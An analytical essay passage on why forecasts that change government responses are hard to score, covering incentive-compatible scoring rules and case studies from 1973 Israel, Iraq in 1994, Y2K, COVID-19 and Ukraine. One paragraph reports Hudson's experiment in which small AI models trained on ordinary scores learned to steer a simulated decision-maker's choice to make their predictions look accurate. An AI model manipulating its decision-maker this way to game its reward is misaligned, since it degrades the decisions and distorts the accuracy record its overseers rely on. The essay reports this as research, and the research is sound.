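An ordinary score can even reward an analyst for lying about the response the government doesn't choose, because it measures only how well the analyst predicts the results of the chosen one, and some responses have more predictable results than others. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt to the Brier score, where lower is better. Applied to a warning, the example has a government choosing between two defences, one that leaves a 50% chance of attack and one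 that leaves a 75% chance. If the analyst reports both numbers honestly, the government picks the better defence and the analyst's expected score is 0.25. If the analyst instead claims that the better defence leaves an 80% risk, the government picks the worse one. The analyst's honest 75% forecast then earns an expected score of 0.1875, and the lie goes undetected because the better defence is never tried.

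Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. As Hudson explains it, their result applies when a decision-maker always takes the action that one expert's forecasts favor. In that case, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that honesty about the chosen action is the expert's best strategy and that the decision-maker picks the best action.

The incentive can be much more dangerous than in their example. Suppose an attack is 95% likely if the government does nothing and 40% likely if it mobilises. After an honest report, the government mobilises and the analyst's expected score is 0.24. The analyst can improve that score to 0.0475 by falsely claiming that the risk is 95% either way, because the government then sees no point in mobilising and the attack remains 95% likely.

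Boeken and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules when the forecaster may face any pattern of government reactions. Even if the target is forecast-invariant, these rules can reward a false number in the branch that the outcome does test. For example, suppose a cautious ministry mobilises only if the analyst promises that this will cut the risk to 1% or less. The true risks are 40% without mobilisation and 5% with it. An honest analyst fails to persuade the ministry and expects a penalty of 0.24. An analyst who promises 1% gets the mobilisation and expects a penalty of about 0.049, only slightly more than if the ministry had mobilised on an honest forecast of 5%.

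Rewarding analysts for correcting each other doesn't help either. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that is choosing between solar and wind power and pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert knows that solar's real chance is only one-third. If the expert corrects the forecast, the company chooses wind, nobody tests the correction and the expert earns nothing. The expert can earn more by also claiming that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, which will probably lose money, and pays the expert for predicting this.

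### Choosing responses at random

One remedy is to give every branch some chance of being tested. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action chosen. The extra weight on unlikely actions makes up for how rarely they are chosen.

In our example, the government might respond to 90% of warnings and randomly withhold the response from the other 10%. When it withholds the response, the analyst's score counts tenfold. When it responds, the score counts 1/0.9 times, or about 1.11. The expected total for an honest analyst is

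0.9 × (1/0.9) × 0.09 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.21 = 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30.

The probabilities cancel out, so the total is the sum of the expected scores in the two branches. An analyst who writes 99% instead of 70% now expects a total of about 0.384, because the exaggeration adds (0.99 − 0.70)² = 0.084. Steering the government towards the more predictable response doesn't help either. If the analyst could persuade the government to choose each response half the time, the total would still be 0.30.

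The drawback is that the government leaves the country undefended in one serious crisis out of ten. Over a hundred crises, this causes about six extra attacks. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule avoids the problem entirely, because strict incentives for honesty require every available action to have some chance of being taken. If the government would never stay passive in a grave crisis, this method can't test what would happen if it did.

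The scores also vary widely. An honest analyst receives a penalty of 4.9 when the government withholds the response and no attack comes, compared with about 0.01 when the government responds and no attack comes. An evaluator would need about 435 crises for the gap between the honest analyst's and the exaggerator's scores to reach twice its standard error. The government would stay passive in about 43 of these crises, which would cause about 26 extra attacks.

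Making the random choice rarer doesn't reduce the number of crises that go without a response. If the government withholds its response in only 1% of crises, the evaluator needs about 4,400 crises, and about 44 of them still go without a response. A single score can also be ten times larger than before. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible payout to the experts grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

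They admit that a manager who uses the plan to choose between two software developers must be willing to hire the slower one at random, which they call "simply not credible behavior". As their 2014 paper puts it, good forecasts help decision-makers understand a choice only if they don't always act on that understanding. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists similar drawbacks and tries to avoid them with peer prediction, where other people's forecasts stand in for a truth that nobody can observe.

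Boeken and colleagues offer a less drastic method that at least removes the advantage of predictable responses. The evaluator collects comparable cases with the same response, compares the forecast with the actual frequency of attacks, and subtracts an estimate of the random noise. An honest analyst scores about zero on average, whether the risk under that response is 10% or 50%. The method needs at least two cases for every response the government chooses, and in practice many more. It can't check forecasts for responses the government never chooses.

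### Tying the score to the government's benefit

A government could instead reward the analyst for good results. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, if a decision-maker follows an expert's recommendation, essentially only one kind of scoring rule ensures that the expert always does best by recommending the right action. That kind of rule gives the expert something like shares in the decision-maker's success.

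Suppose an attack would cause the country a loss of 100 units and mobilisation a loss of 15. In the original example, the expected loss is 70 if the government does nothing and 10 + 15 = 25 if it mobilises. An analyst whose pay falls slightly with each unit of loss therefore wants the government to mobilise. Where mobilisation cuts the risk from 95% to 40%, the expected losses are 95 and 55, so the analyst no longer gains by calling resistance useless. The analyst also loses pay by raising pointless alarm. If the risk is 10% without mobilisation and 2% with it, frightening the government into mobilising raises the expected loss from 10 to 17.

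However, the rule doesn't punish an exaggeration that leaves the decision unchanged. In the original example, reports of 70% and 99% lead to the same mobilisation and therefore the same pay. This may not matter if the government only wants good decisions, but it matters a great deal if the government later uses the 99% to justify another policy, or if an evaluator wants to know how good the analyst's judgement is.

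Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty about the expected benefit of the recommended action, but not about the probabilities of particular outcomes. Suppose an invasion costs 100 units and a border incursion costs 30. The expected loss is 10 units whether the chances of invasion and incursion are 9.7% and 1% or 1% and 30%. The rule can't penalise an analyst for reporting one pair of probabilities in place of the other, though a general would prepare for them very differently.

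Extra rewards for accuracy would again give the expert a reason to recommend the wrong action. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. An expert rewarded by Brier score recommends the bad action because its result is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues offer a partial solution for cases where the decision-maker knows that the best action beats every other by at least some minimum amount. The decision-maker can then add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh that difference. The bonus makes the expert report honestly about the chosen action, but forecasts about the actions not taken remain unchecked.

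The decision-maker also needs a way to measure benefit. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify what they value, and that an outcome might change their values or their ability to report them honestly. The objection has less force if the government only has to judge afterwards how well things went, but a government that let an attack happen may not judge this reliably. Luck also matters, because an analyst who gave excellent advice loses money if the enemy attacks anyway.

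Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when a government consults several experts, none should be able to bet against the project and so profit if it goes badly. Analysts may also have their own reasons to prefer one response. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who care about the decision itself, such as an army officer who would gain a command from a mobilisation. Chen and colleagues credit Boutilier with one answer, which is to compensate such experts when the decision goes against their interests. But Boutilier's model covers only events that the decision doesn't affect.

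### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two forecasters and paying each one the difference between their own score and the other's. If the government chooses a response with predictable results, both forecasters score better but the difference between their scores stays the same, so neither gains by steering the government towards it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can work.

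In the earlier example, an attack is 95% likely if the government does nothing and 40% likely if it mobilises. One analyst falsely reports 95% for both, and a rival reports the truth. In Hudson's main version, the government believes the more hopeful forecast for each response, so it mobilises. The liar's expected Brier score is then 0.5425 and the rival's is 0.24, so the liar loses the contest by about 0.30 on average. The same lie greatly benefited an analyst working alone.

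Scoring still does little to deter false forecasts for the untested branch, because lying about it usually doesn't hurt the forecaster's score. If one analyst puts the no-response risk in the original example at 99% instead of 70%, the government still mobilises and nobody scores that number. A rival could expose the exaggeration only by making inaction look safer than mobilisation, for example by putting its risk at 9%. The government would then do nothing and an attack would follow 70% of the time, so the rival's 9% would on average score worse than the liar's 99%. Under the Brier score, the rival would do worse even if the liar claimed that attack was certain. A logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for calling something impossible that then happens, so under that rule the rival could improve their relative score by exposing a claim of certainty.

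Hudson describes a stricter version in which the government picks a response on which the forecasters disagree, whenever there is one. This gives them a strict reason to be honest about everything, but only if they all know the true probabilities exactly. If one analyst's forecast for inaction was 70% and another's was 71%, the government might have to leave the country undefended to settle the matter. A gentler version picks at random among the responses that the government would be willing to risk. Because it never requires a catastrophic choice, it can't test the forecast of a catastrophe.

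Even the basic theorem assumes that all the forecasters have the same information, which is rarely true of rival intelligence services. A service with an excellent source on one possible response would have reason to steer the government towards that response, because it could expect to beat its rival there. The competition also measures only relative accuracy, so two analysts with the same blind spot both score zero. The theorem rules out such shared errors on the assumption that each analyst knows the truth, which isn't the case when they share a blind spot.

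Hudson tested the idea on small AI models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about the chosen action by influencing which one the simulated decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training avoided both problems. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, fastest when the two competing predictions differed slightly. These results suggest that modest differences in information needn't ruin the method, though the experiment did not resemble a rivalry between agencies with secrets.

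Competition between forecasters can also help when the list of possible responses is long. Hudson proves that a government can repeatedly split the list in half and use the competing forecasts to discard one half, without distorting the forecasters' incentives. Narrowing 32 carefully defined responses to one would take five comparisons.

### A conditional warning that people read as a plain one

The public can misunderstand even a well-written conditional forecast. On 16 March 2020 Imperial College London's COVID-19 Response Team, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. The British government acknowledged that the modelling had informed its policy. The best-known figure was about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain "in an unmitigated epidemic", a condition included in the sentence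 that Links Medicus (2020) quoted two days later. The report also covered other responses, and National Review pointed out that some scenarios in which the country locked down whenever necessary had fewer than 20,000 deaths.

Britain locked down later that month. Ferguson then told Parliament that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000, and TheBlaze reported that he had "drastically revised his estimates". But the government had chosen a different response, and 20,000 was his estimate for that response. He told critics that the figure of 500,000 still applied to an epidemic without countermeasures, according to The Washington Times (2020). The Scottish fact-checkers at The Ferret later still had to correct a graphic which claimed that he had predicted 500,000 British deaths.

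The team's definition of "no response" made the misunderstanding worse. AIER, an American free-market think tank, defended Ferguson against the charge of revising the estimate, but noted that the figure of 510,000 deaths assumed no new policies and no change in anyone's behaviour. People who hear such a forecast will stay at home without waiting for orders, so the forecast can change the outcome even if the government does nothing. Ferguson told the New Statesman (2020) that 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen", and that the estimate that influenced policy was the one for doing everything short of a lockdown. A more useful baseline would have been an epidemic in which the government does nothing new and people react however they like.

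The lower estimate was tested and proved too low, as Britain's recorded deaths passed 20,000 before the end of April 2020. How far this counts against the model depends on how closely the real lockdown matched the one in the scenario, including its starting date. Even a tested forecast is therefore hard to score when the government response it assumes is loosely defined.

Nobody could test the forecast of 510,000 deaths directly. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reported that Imperial researchers later used another model to estimate that countermeasures had prevented 470,000 British deaths by 4 May, but that estimate is also untested. Critics looked to Sweden, which avoided a strict lockdown. The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew* compares Sweden's death toll with Imperial's forecast of up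 to 90,157 deaths there in an unmitigated epidemic. Sweden had far fewer, which is some evidence that the model was too pessimistic. But Swedes also kept their distance and their government banned large gatherings, so the death toll doesn't test the forecast for an epidemic in which nobody responds.

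## Finding out what would have happened without the response

When a government acts on a warning and nothing happens, an evaluator can learn little from the outcome about whether the analyst judged the danger well or whether the response prevented anything.

Suppose a good analyst and an alarmist would both tell the government that an attack is 70% likely unless it responds. When the good analyst writes this, the risk is 70% without a response and 10% with one. When the alarmist writes it, the actual risk is 5% without a response and 1% with one. The evaluator has one warning and doesn't know which kind of analyst wrote it.

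| What happened | Chance if the analyst is good | Chance if the analyst is an alarmist | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government responded, no attack | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Government responded, attack | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Government did nothing, no attack | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Government did nothing, attack | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 |

The *likelihood ratio* is the first chance divided by the second, and the evaluator multiplies their earlier odds by it. Starting from even odds, a quiet outcome after a response lowers the probability that the analyst is good from 50% to about 48%. An attack after an ignored warning raises it to 93%. An attack that comes despite the response is also strong evidence that the analyst is good, with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1.

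The table also shows why the evaluator has to find out how much the government did. A quiet outcome counts about three to one against the analyst if the government did nothing, but it is almost no evidence either way if the government responded fully.

Whether the response prevented an attack is a separate question. In the earlier calibration example, about 60 of the good analyst's 90 quiet outcomes were prevented attacks, compared with only 4 of the alarmist's 99, again assuming that responding never provokes an attack. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two analysts should put the chance that this response prevented an attack at about 34%. To revise that estimate much, the evaluator needs evidence other than the outcome.

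### Evidence other than the outcome

Suppose historians later get into the enemy's archives. If the attack was coming, they have a 60% chance of finding a dated order to launch it. If it wasn't, they have a 6% chance of finding one anyway, perhaps because the enemy issued it as part of a bluff. Finding the order raises the 34% to about 84%, and searching without finding one lowers it to about 18%. The numbers are invented, but an evaluator who writes down such numbers has to consider how likely the same document would be if no attack had been coming.

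By that test, a war plan is much weaker evidence than a dated order, because armies plan for many wars they never start. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Israel had Egypt's detailed plan of attack from a spy before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, but its military analysts still thought war unlikely.

A lack of witnesses may also be weak evidence that no attack was coming. After that war, Israel questioned 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers and found only one who had known on 3 October that the attack would come on the 6th. Of 18 captured colonels, four had known by the 4th. If Egypt had called off the attack on 4 October, almost nobody in its army could have testified that it had been coming.

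An adversary's preparations before the response are easier to observe than its intentions. They are most useful as evidence when an army would make them only for a real attack, but a competent adversary tries to avoid such preparations. In October 1973 Egypt called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise.

Timing can also help. An adversary that began to withdraw before it knew about the response wasn't reacting to it. One that began to withdraw a day or two afterwards probably was, but it may have been bluffing and decided that the bluff had gone far enough.

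An evaluator can sometimes look at a similar place that didn't respond to the warning. The comparison works only if that place faced the same danger and didn't benefit from precautions that others took. A near miss can be evidence of danger without a comparison. For example, if an inspector finds a cracked bolt in an aircraft, the crack is evidence of danger even though the aircraft never crashed.

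### Israel in May and October 1973

In April 1973, Ashraf Marwan, a member of the Egyptian elite who spied for Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, warned that Egypt would start a war in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence told the cabinet that the probability was "very low". The army still called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, and Egypt did not attack that May.

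Brookings writes that this proved military intelligence right. Many people in Israel and the West came to believe instead that Egypt and Syria had been about to attack and that Israel's measures deterred them. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects this view, using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not consider war imminent, that their measures were meant for the medium and long term, and that the army mobilised the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

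The parade is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because an Egyptian officer who saw Israeli reservists reporting for duty might not have known why they had come. The Egyptian memoirs are more direct evidence on whether there was an attack to deter. But the size and purpose of the call-up affect how Israel should have judged Marwan afterwards. If Israel made a serious military response, the quiet May was almost no evidence against him. If it only held a parade, it had in effect ignored his warning, and by the figures in the table the quiet May counted about three to one against him.

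A third possibility is that somebody postponed the war. Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, took credit for getting the Soviet Union to make President Anwar Sadat of Egypt wait until after a superpower summit in June. But *We Will be Two Ismails*, a chapter on the diplomacy of those months, says the allies had already settled on October for their joint offensive. Brookings dates the choice later, to a secret meeting in August at which Egyptian and Syrian commanders tentatively picked early October. Both accounts can be right if the allies chose the season first and the day afterwards. Much of Egypt's artillery, bridging equipment and air defence stayed near the canal when its spring exercise ended, which is equally consistent with a postponed attack and with one that Egypt had always intended for the autumn.

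American assessments from that May are some evidence that no attack was imminent, but they don't settle the matter. The CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973) found that the Arab moves could be preparations for war but were also part of an effort to put psychological pressure on Israel and the United States. Saunders (1973), in *WSAG Meeting on Mid East Tensions*, told Kissinger that Egypt's mock air raids and civil defence exercises were not practical steps towards war. Two days later the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), a National Intelligence Estimate, judged that Sadat was making threats in the hope that Washington would press Israel, though the campaign might get out of control. These assessments are not fully independent of the Israeli view, since the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later recalled an American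 assumption that "the Israelis know best".

On 3 October, Aryeh Shalev, the head of research at military intelligence, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the risk of war was low and reminded her that his service had been right in May. By then Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries there, up from 2. Meir shook Shalev's hand and thanked him for calming her down. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later.

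Even if Marwan's April warning was a false alarm, it could not justify much confidence in October that there would be no war. On the table's figures, it should have made Israel at most about three times more sceptical of one source. The Syrian build-up and the evacuation of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria, which began on 5 October, were separate evidence.

Historians disagree about how much Shalev's reassurance mattered. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders and that their failure to mobilise was a political decision they had imposed on the army long before. In his account, Sadat offered a route to peace through Kissinger in February, Meir rejected it, and Israel then waited for the war that would follow. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* quotes Mordechai Gazit, a former director-general under Meir, who blamed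 Dayan's and the chief of staff's "complete trust" in the standing army. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* adds that in the spring the government had told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, and that the army ignored this order when the time came.

The meeting of 3 October therefore shows that an official used the quiet May to play down a real danger and that the prime minister found this comforting, but not that Israel would have mobilised in time if the April warning had never happened. Kipnis's account also raises the possibility, which the argument about deterrence leaves out, that negotiation might have prevented the war. Kissinger told Meir afterwards that "during 1973, the war could have been prevented".

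### Iraqi troops near Kuwait in 1994

In early October 1994 Iraq moved troops towards the border with Kuwait, which it had invaded in 1990 after a similar build-up. The United States sent forces to the Gulf in Operation Vigilant Warrior. Iraq did not invade, and on 10 November it formally recognised Kuwait's independence.

Iraq had the means to attack. Eisenstadt (1994), in *Iraq's Military Capabilities*, counted 400,000 men and 2,200 tanks, which made its armed forces the largest in the Gulf, although much weaker than in 1991. But Iraq also had a reason to bluff, because it wanted the United Nations to lift economic sanctions. The Independent reported that thousands of Iraqis were said to be volunteering to fight to the death if the sanctions stayed. In the same report, the information minister of Kuwait, which had more reason than anyone to fear an invasion, said that the Iraqi troops near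 the border were not in an offensive posture.

The timing is consistent with Iraq reacting to the American response. US Central Command activated its crisis team on 7 October, and President Bill Clinton publicly promised a strong response on the 10th. European Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that on the 11th Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the United Nations, saw signs that a few Iraqi troops were moving north, away from Kuwait, but still needed to corroborate them. The same day, the Kuwaiti minister told an American network that he saw no clear withdrawal and that troops were massing. If Iraq turned around on about the 11th, it did so after the Americans had shown that they would fight. But Iraq might also have stopped then if it had moved its troops only to draw attention to sanctions.

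Testimony from inside the regime gives more support to the warning. According to the online article *Operation Vigilant Warrior*, a participant in a meeting on 11 September 1994 said after the US invasion of 2003 that Saddam Hussein had decided that September to invade Kuwait. The participant said he had opposed the plan at the meeting. If that is accurate, the threat was real and Saddam abandoned the plan within the following month. However, the witness was speaking years later, after the regime had fallen, and his account reflects well on him because it shows him opposing a dictator.

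A document or recording from the time would be better evidence. American forces captured many of both in Iraq, and The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) describes an archive of them at the US National Defense University. A tape of the September meeting would be about as valuable as the dated order in the earlier example. With only the timing and the testimony, it seems more likely than not that the deployment prevented something, but one evaluator could defend putting the chance at 60% and another at 85%.

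### The millennium bug

In the late 1990s, experts warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their software stored years as two digits and would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on "Y2K" repairs. The Conversation puts the worldwide cost at around $300 billion, and other estimates are higher. Only minor faults occurred on the day, and many people decided that the warnings had been hype.

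Y2K allows comparisons that Israel in 1973 does not, because some countries did far less to prepare than others. Russia was the favourite example. Nextgov (1999) reported that Russia's defence ministry had decided not to examine every line of code because it was short of time. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* says that Russia, China and small African nations spent little and had few problems, and treats this as evidence that the scare was at least partly a con. Other writers point to Italy, Spain and South Korea.

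Quiet outcomes in several countries that neglected the bug are much better evidence than a quiet outcome in one. If neglecting the bug gave each of five countries an independent 50% chance of serious disruption, the chance that all five would escape it would be only about 3%.

However, the countries were not independent tests, and they may not have faced the same danger as Britain or the United States. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping with failures. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, which compares the United States with Russia, likewise concludes that the two countries reached the same outcome for different reasons. The Conversation objects that the comparison overlooks software patches. When a manufacturer repairs a program for its American customers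 and sends the update abroad, a country that spent nothing is partly protected too.

These replies work less well for Italy and Spain, which are rich countries with plenty of computers. Their experience suggests that some of the repair work elsewhere was unnecessary, or that organisations could have done it later and more cheaply. It can't show that doing no repairs anywhere would have been safe, because no country was cut off from the repairs made in others.

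The repair work produced direct evidence that the faults were real. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, Frank Petersmark, an executive at an American insurance company, says there was "no question" that the code his staff examined would have failed without repairs. A few systems also failed despite the repairs. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* mentions satellites that stopped working for hours, and argues that such failures would have been big news in any other week.

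These near misses confirm that unrepaired systems would have failed, but a failed billing program is much less serious than a failed power grid. The Y2K warnings combined a claim about faulty code, which engineers could check, with predictions about how failures would spread through the economy, which they mostly could not. An evaluator can credit the claim about code without accepting the predictions. Comparing countries is most useful for judging whether the last few billions of spending were worth it, and the comparison supports the sceptics on that question.

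### Public warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 after months of public American warnings, so an evaluator knows the danger was real. In the table, an attack despite a response favours the good analyst by 10 to 1, or by 14 to 1 if the response had no effect, which is the same ratio as for an ignored warning. NBC Washington reported that the invasion went largely as the Biden administration had described it in December, with nearly 200,000 troops around Ukraine attacking from several directions. An alarmist who predicted wars at random would rarely get the place, scale and form of the attack right.

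The effect of the public warnings is much harder to judge. Jones (2026) writes in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, that President Joe Biden released intelligence to deter Russia, and also to counter Russian disinformation, unite the NATO allies and reassure those closest to Russia. Deterrence failed, and Jones discusses the limits of using public disclosure to dissuade an adversary. The warnings may still have delayed the invasion or made it smaller, and NBC Washington expected people to debate this for years.

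What Russia would have done without the response depends partly on when President Vladimir Putin decided to invade Ukraine. Stars and Stripes (2022) quotes an official in Brussels who said that exposing Russia's plans was meant to reduce the risk of invasion, but that the Russians had done what they "planned for a long time ago". But American intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that Putin made the final decision only shortly before the attack, and that CIA reports in December and January had described him as still undecided.

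A government can plan an invasion for a year and decide on it in the last week, so both accounts may be true. If Putin was still undecided in January, the American campaign had a real chance to change his mind, and the risk of war without it was below 100%. The campaign might also have pushed him toward war, for example by making it embarrassing to back down. If he had decided long before, the disclosures could at most have affected the timing or details of the invasion.

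Even if Russia did delay the invasion, it would be hard to show that the warnings were the reason. The Winter Olympics in Beijing ended four days before the invasion, and some Western officials had said in advance that Putin would not want to spoil them for China. An evaluator would need Russian records showing an earlier planned date, and why it was changed, to tell whether the warnings or the Olympics caused the delay.

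Public disclosure can also make such evidence harder to get. Jones points out that an adversary learns from each declassified report whom the United States is watching and can tighten its security. Intelligence services may then lose the source that could have confirmed why the adversary changed its plans.

### Scoring only the scenarios that came close to reality

Some warnings forecast what will happen under each of several scenarios, so an evaluator can score only the forecast whose assumptions came closest to what happened. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to assess 14 public rounds of projections that the Hub made between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the following 12 to 52 weeks, and the Hub combined their results.

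Each round had four scenarios. In most rounds, these combined two uncertain factors with two settings each, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. The Hub wanted the true value of each factor to fall between its two settings. Howerton and colleagues found adequate data to check 19 of the 28 factors, and the true value fell between the settings for 14 of them.

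In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that none of the four scenarios accounted for took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and made them all obsolete. Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after such a variant caused more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to the real figures. Where the data couldn't separate two scenarios, they kept both. This left 292 weeks and 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

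They chose which scenario to compare with reality by how closely its assumptions matched what happened, not by how many deaths it projected. Picking the projection closest to the actual death toll would have made even poor models look good.

For the scenarios they kept, the combined projection's 95% ranges contained the true figure about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. The combined projection's errors were 39% to 58% lower, depending on what it projected, than those from assuming that cases would stay at their current level. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use much newer data. It correctly projected a rise in only 24% of the weeks when infections, admissions or deaths were rising.

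Howerton and colleagues then tested their choice of scenarios. If the models were sound and the chosen scenarios were the closest to reality, those scenarios should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 cases. In the other 18, a scenario with less realistic assumptions did at least as well, so some projections were apparently right for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that underestimates how fast a virus spreads can look accurate in a scenario that assumes too few vaccinations, because the two errors cancel out.

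The method was weakest on distancing and other restrictions, the subject that matters most for self-negating warnings. Four early rounds included assumptions about these restrictions, but Howerton and colleagues could find no data detailed enough to show which assumption came true, so they had to treat them all as realistic. The scenarios that nobody followed remain untested. Howerton and colleagues also did not test how well the Hub predicted the difference between acting and not acting, although they note that a decision-maker needs this comparison.

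They suggest a stricter approach for future work, rerunning the old models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred. Any remaining error would then come from the model. An evaluator could similarly test an intelligence warning by applying the analyst's original reasoning to the mobilisation the government carried out, with its actual size and date. This is easier if the analyst wrote the reasoning down in enough detail for somebody else to apply it. Otherwise the analyst will be revising the forecast already knowing what happened.

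### Hindsight and motives

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think an outcome was predictable once they know it. It distorts judgements of warnings in both directions, because a threat that came to nothing seems flimsy afterwards and the clues to a real attack seem obvious. The Brookings account, whose author had worked with Israeli intelligence officers, concedes that "everything always looks clear after the fact" but still criticises them.

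In the spring of 1973, a State Department memo gave a "better than even bet" that war would break out by autumn. When the memo came to light decades later, Jewish Journal reported that the US government had known five months in advance that a conflict was "imminent". Readers took a forecast of slightly more than 50% as a clear warning because they knew that war had broken out in October. If Sadat had made peace that summer, they would probably see the same memo as a minor case of official alarmism.

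One precaution is to choose evaluators who don't know what happened and give them only the evidence that existed before the outcome. Almost anyone who studies the Middle East would recognise the Yom Kippur War, so whoever prepares the files could remove the names and dates and present the Syrian deployments of May and October 1973 side by side. Seeing 250 tanks in one file and 850 in the other, an evaluator would have little reason to think the second deployment was safe just because no attack followed the first.

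Most of the witnesses in these cases also had something to gain. Kissinger could present himself as the man who had delayed a war. Eli Zeira ran Israeli military intelligence in 1973 and lost his job over the war. He later claimed that Marwan had been a double agent, and the former head of the Mossad sued him. The managers who paid for Y2K repairs mostly defended the expense, while Computerworld found the doubters among executives above and below them. People who had worried about the bug could protect themselves by keeping quiet. Slate suggests that embarrassment helps explain why no government, company or university had seriously investigated whether the money was well spent.

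A witness's motive affects how much a statement should count, though it doesn't make the statement false. The evaluator can ask how likely the witness would have been to say the same thing if it were untrue. If an official would be equally likely to claim to have prevented a war whether or not one was coming, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the estimate. Meir's televised statement on the first evening of the war, "We were not surprised", is harder to dismiss. It defended her government against the charge of having missed the attack, but it also left her open to the question of why she had not called up the reserves sooner.

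## Measuring how far responses distort an accuracy record

If an evaluator can't tell whether one warning prevented an attack, many people who study or practise intelligence analysis doubt that examining a few hundred would help. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, took one version of this objection from Avi Shlaim, who had written about the Yom Kippur War. When a warning leads the enemy to cancel an attack, Shlaim wrote, "successes may be indistinguishable from failures."

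A misleading record can also lead a country to disregard good advice. Betts reports that Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. After May passed quietly, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he couldn't persuade his colleagues when he was right. If Israel's preparations helped keep May quiet, his colleagues were treating a success as a reason to doubt him.

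### The dispute over measuring accuracy

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) paraphrases objections its authors hear from working analysts. One is policy feedback, in which a forecast influences policy and the policy changes the outcome. Analysts add that people rarely know whether a forecast influenced policy at all, and they conclude that nobody can measure accuracy. The objection depends mostly on this lack of knowledge, because an evaluator could correct for policy feedback of a known size.

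Intelligence agencies have tried to measure their own accuracy. Riehle describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee classed 25 of its 36 assessments of communist intentions as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The US Office of National Estimates began similar "validity studies" of its work in 1955. Abbot Smith, who later ran the office, tried to calculate what share of its judgements were right and decided it was impossible. One obstacle was that government responses to forecasts could change the outcomes. In addition, some forecasts were too vague to check, others concerned events still under way, and foreign governments kept their decisions secret. The US office that grades intelligence products today usually grades the quality of the analysis but not its accuracy.

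*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) is the best-known defence of scoring intelligence estimates for accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer five objections: a probability is never simply right or wrong, every intelligence question is unique, no rigorous scoring method exists, analysts would have to write numbers instead of words like "likely", and the work would cost too much. Policy feedback isn't among them, although they cite work by Lehner's group and by Stephen Marrin, one of the scholars Riehle credits with the idea of the self-negating prophecy.

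Their answers don't cover it implicitly either. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare an analyst to a poker player, who may win a few hands with poor judgement but will be found out over many. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many hands, but successful responses to warnings push the record in one direction, so adding more forecasts doesn't remove the distortion. They also say that analysts can't raise their average scores by gaming a proper scoring rule, but this is true only if the forecasts don't affect the events.

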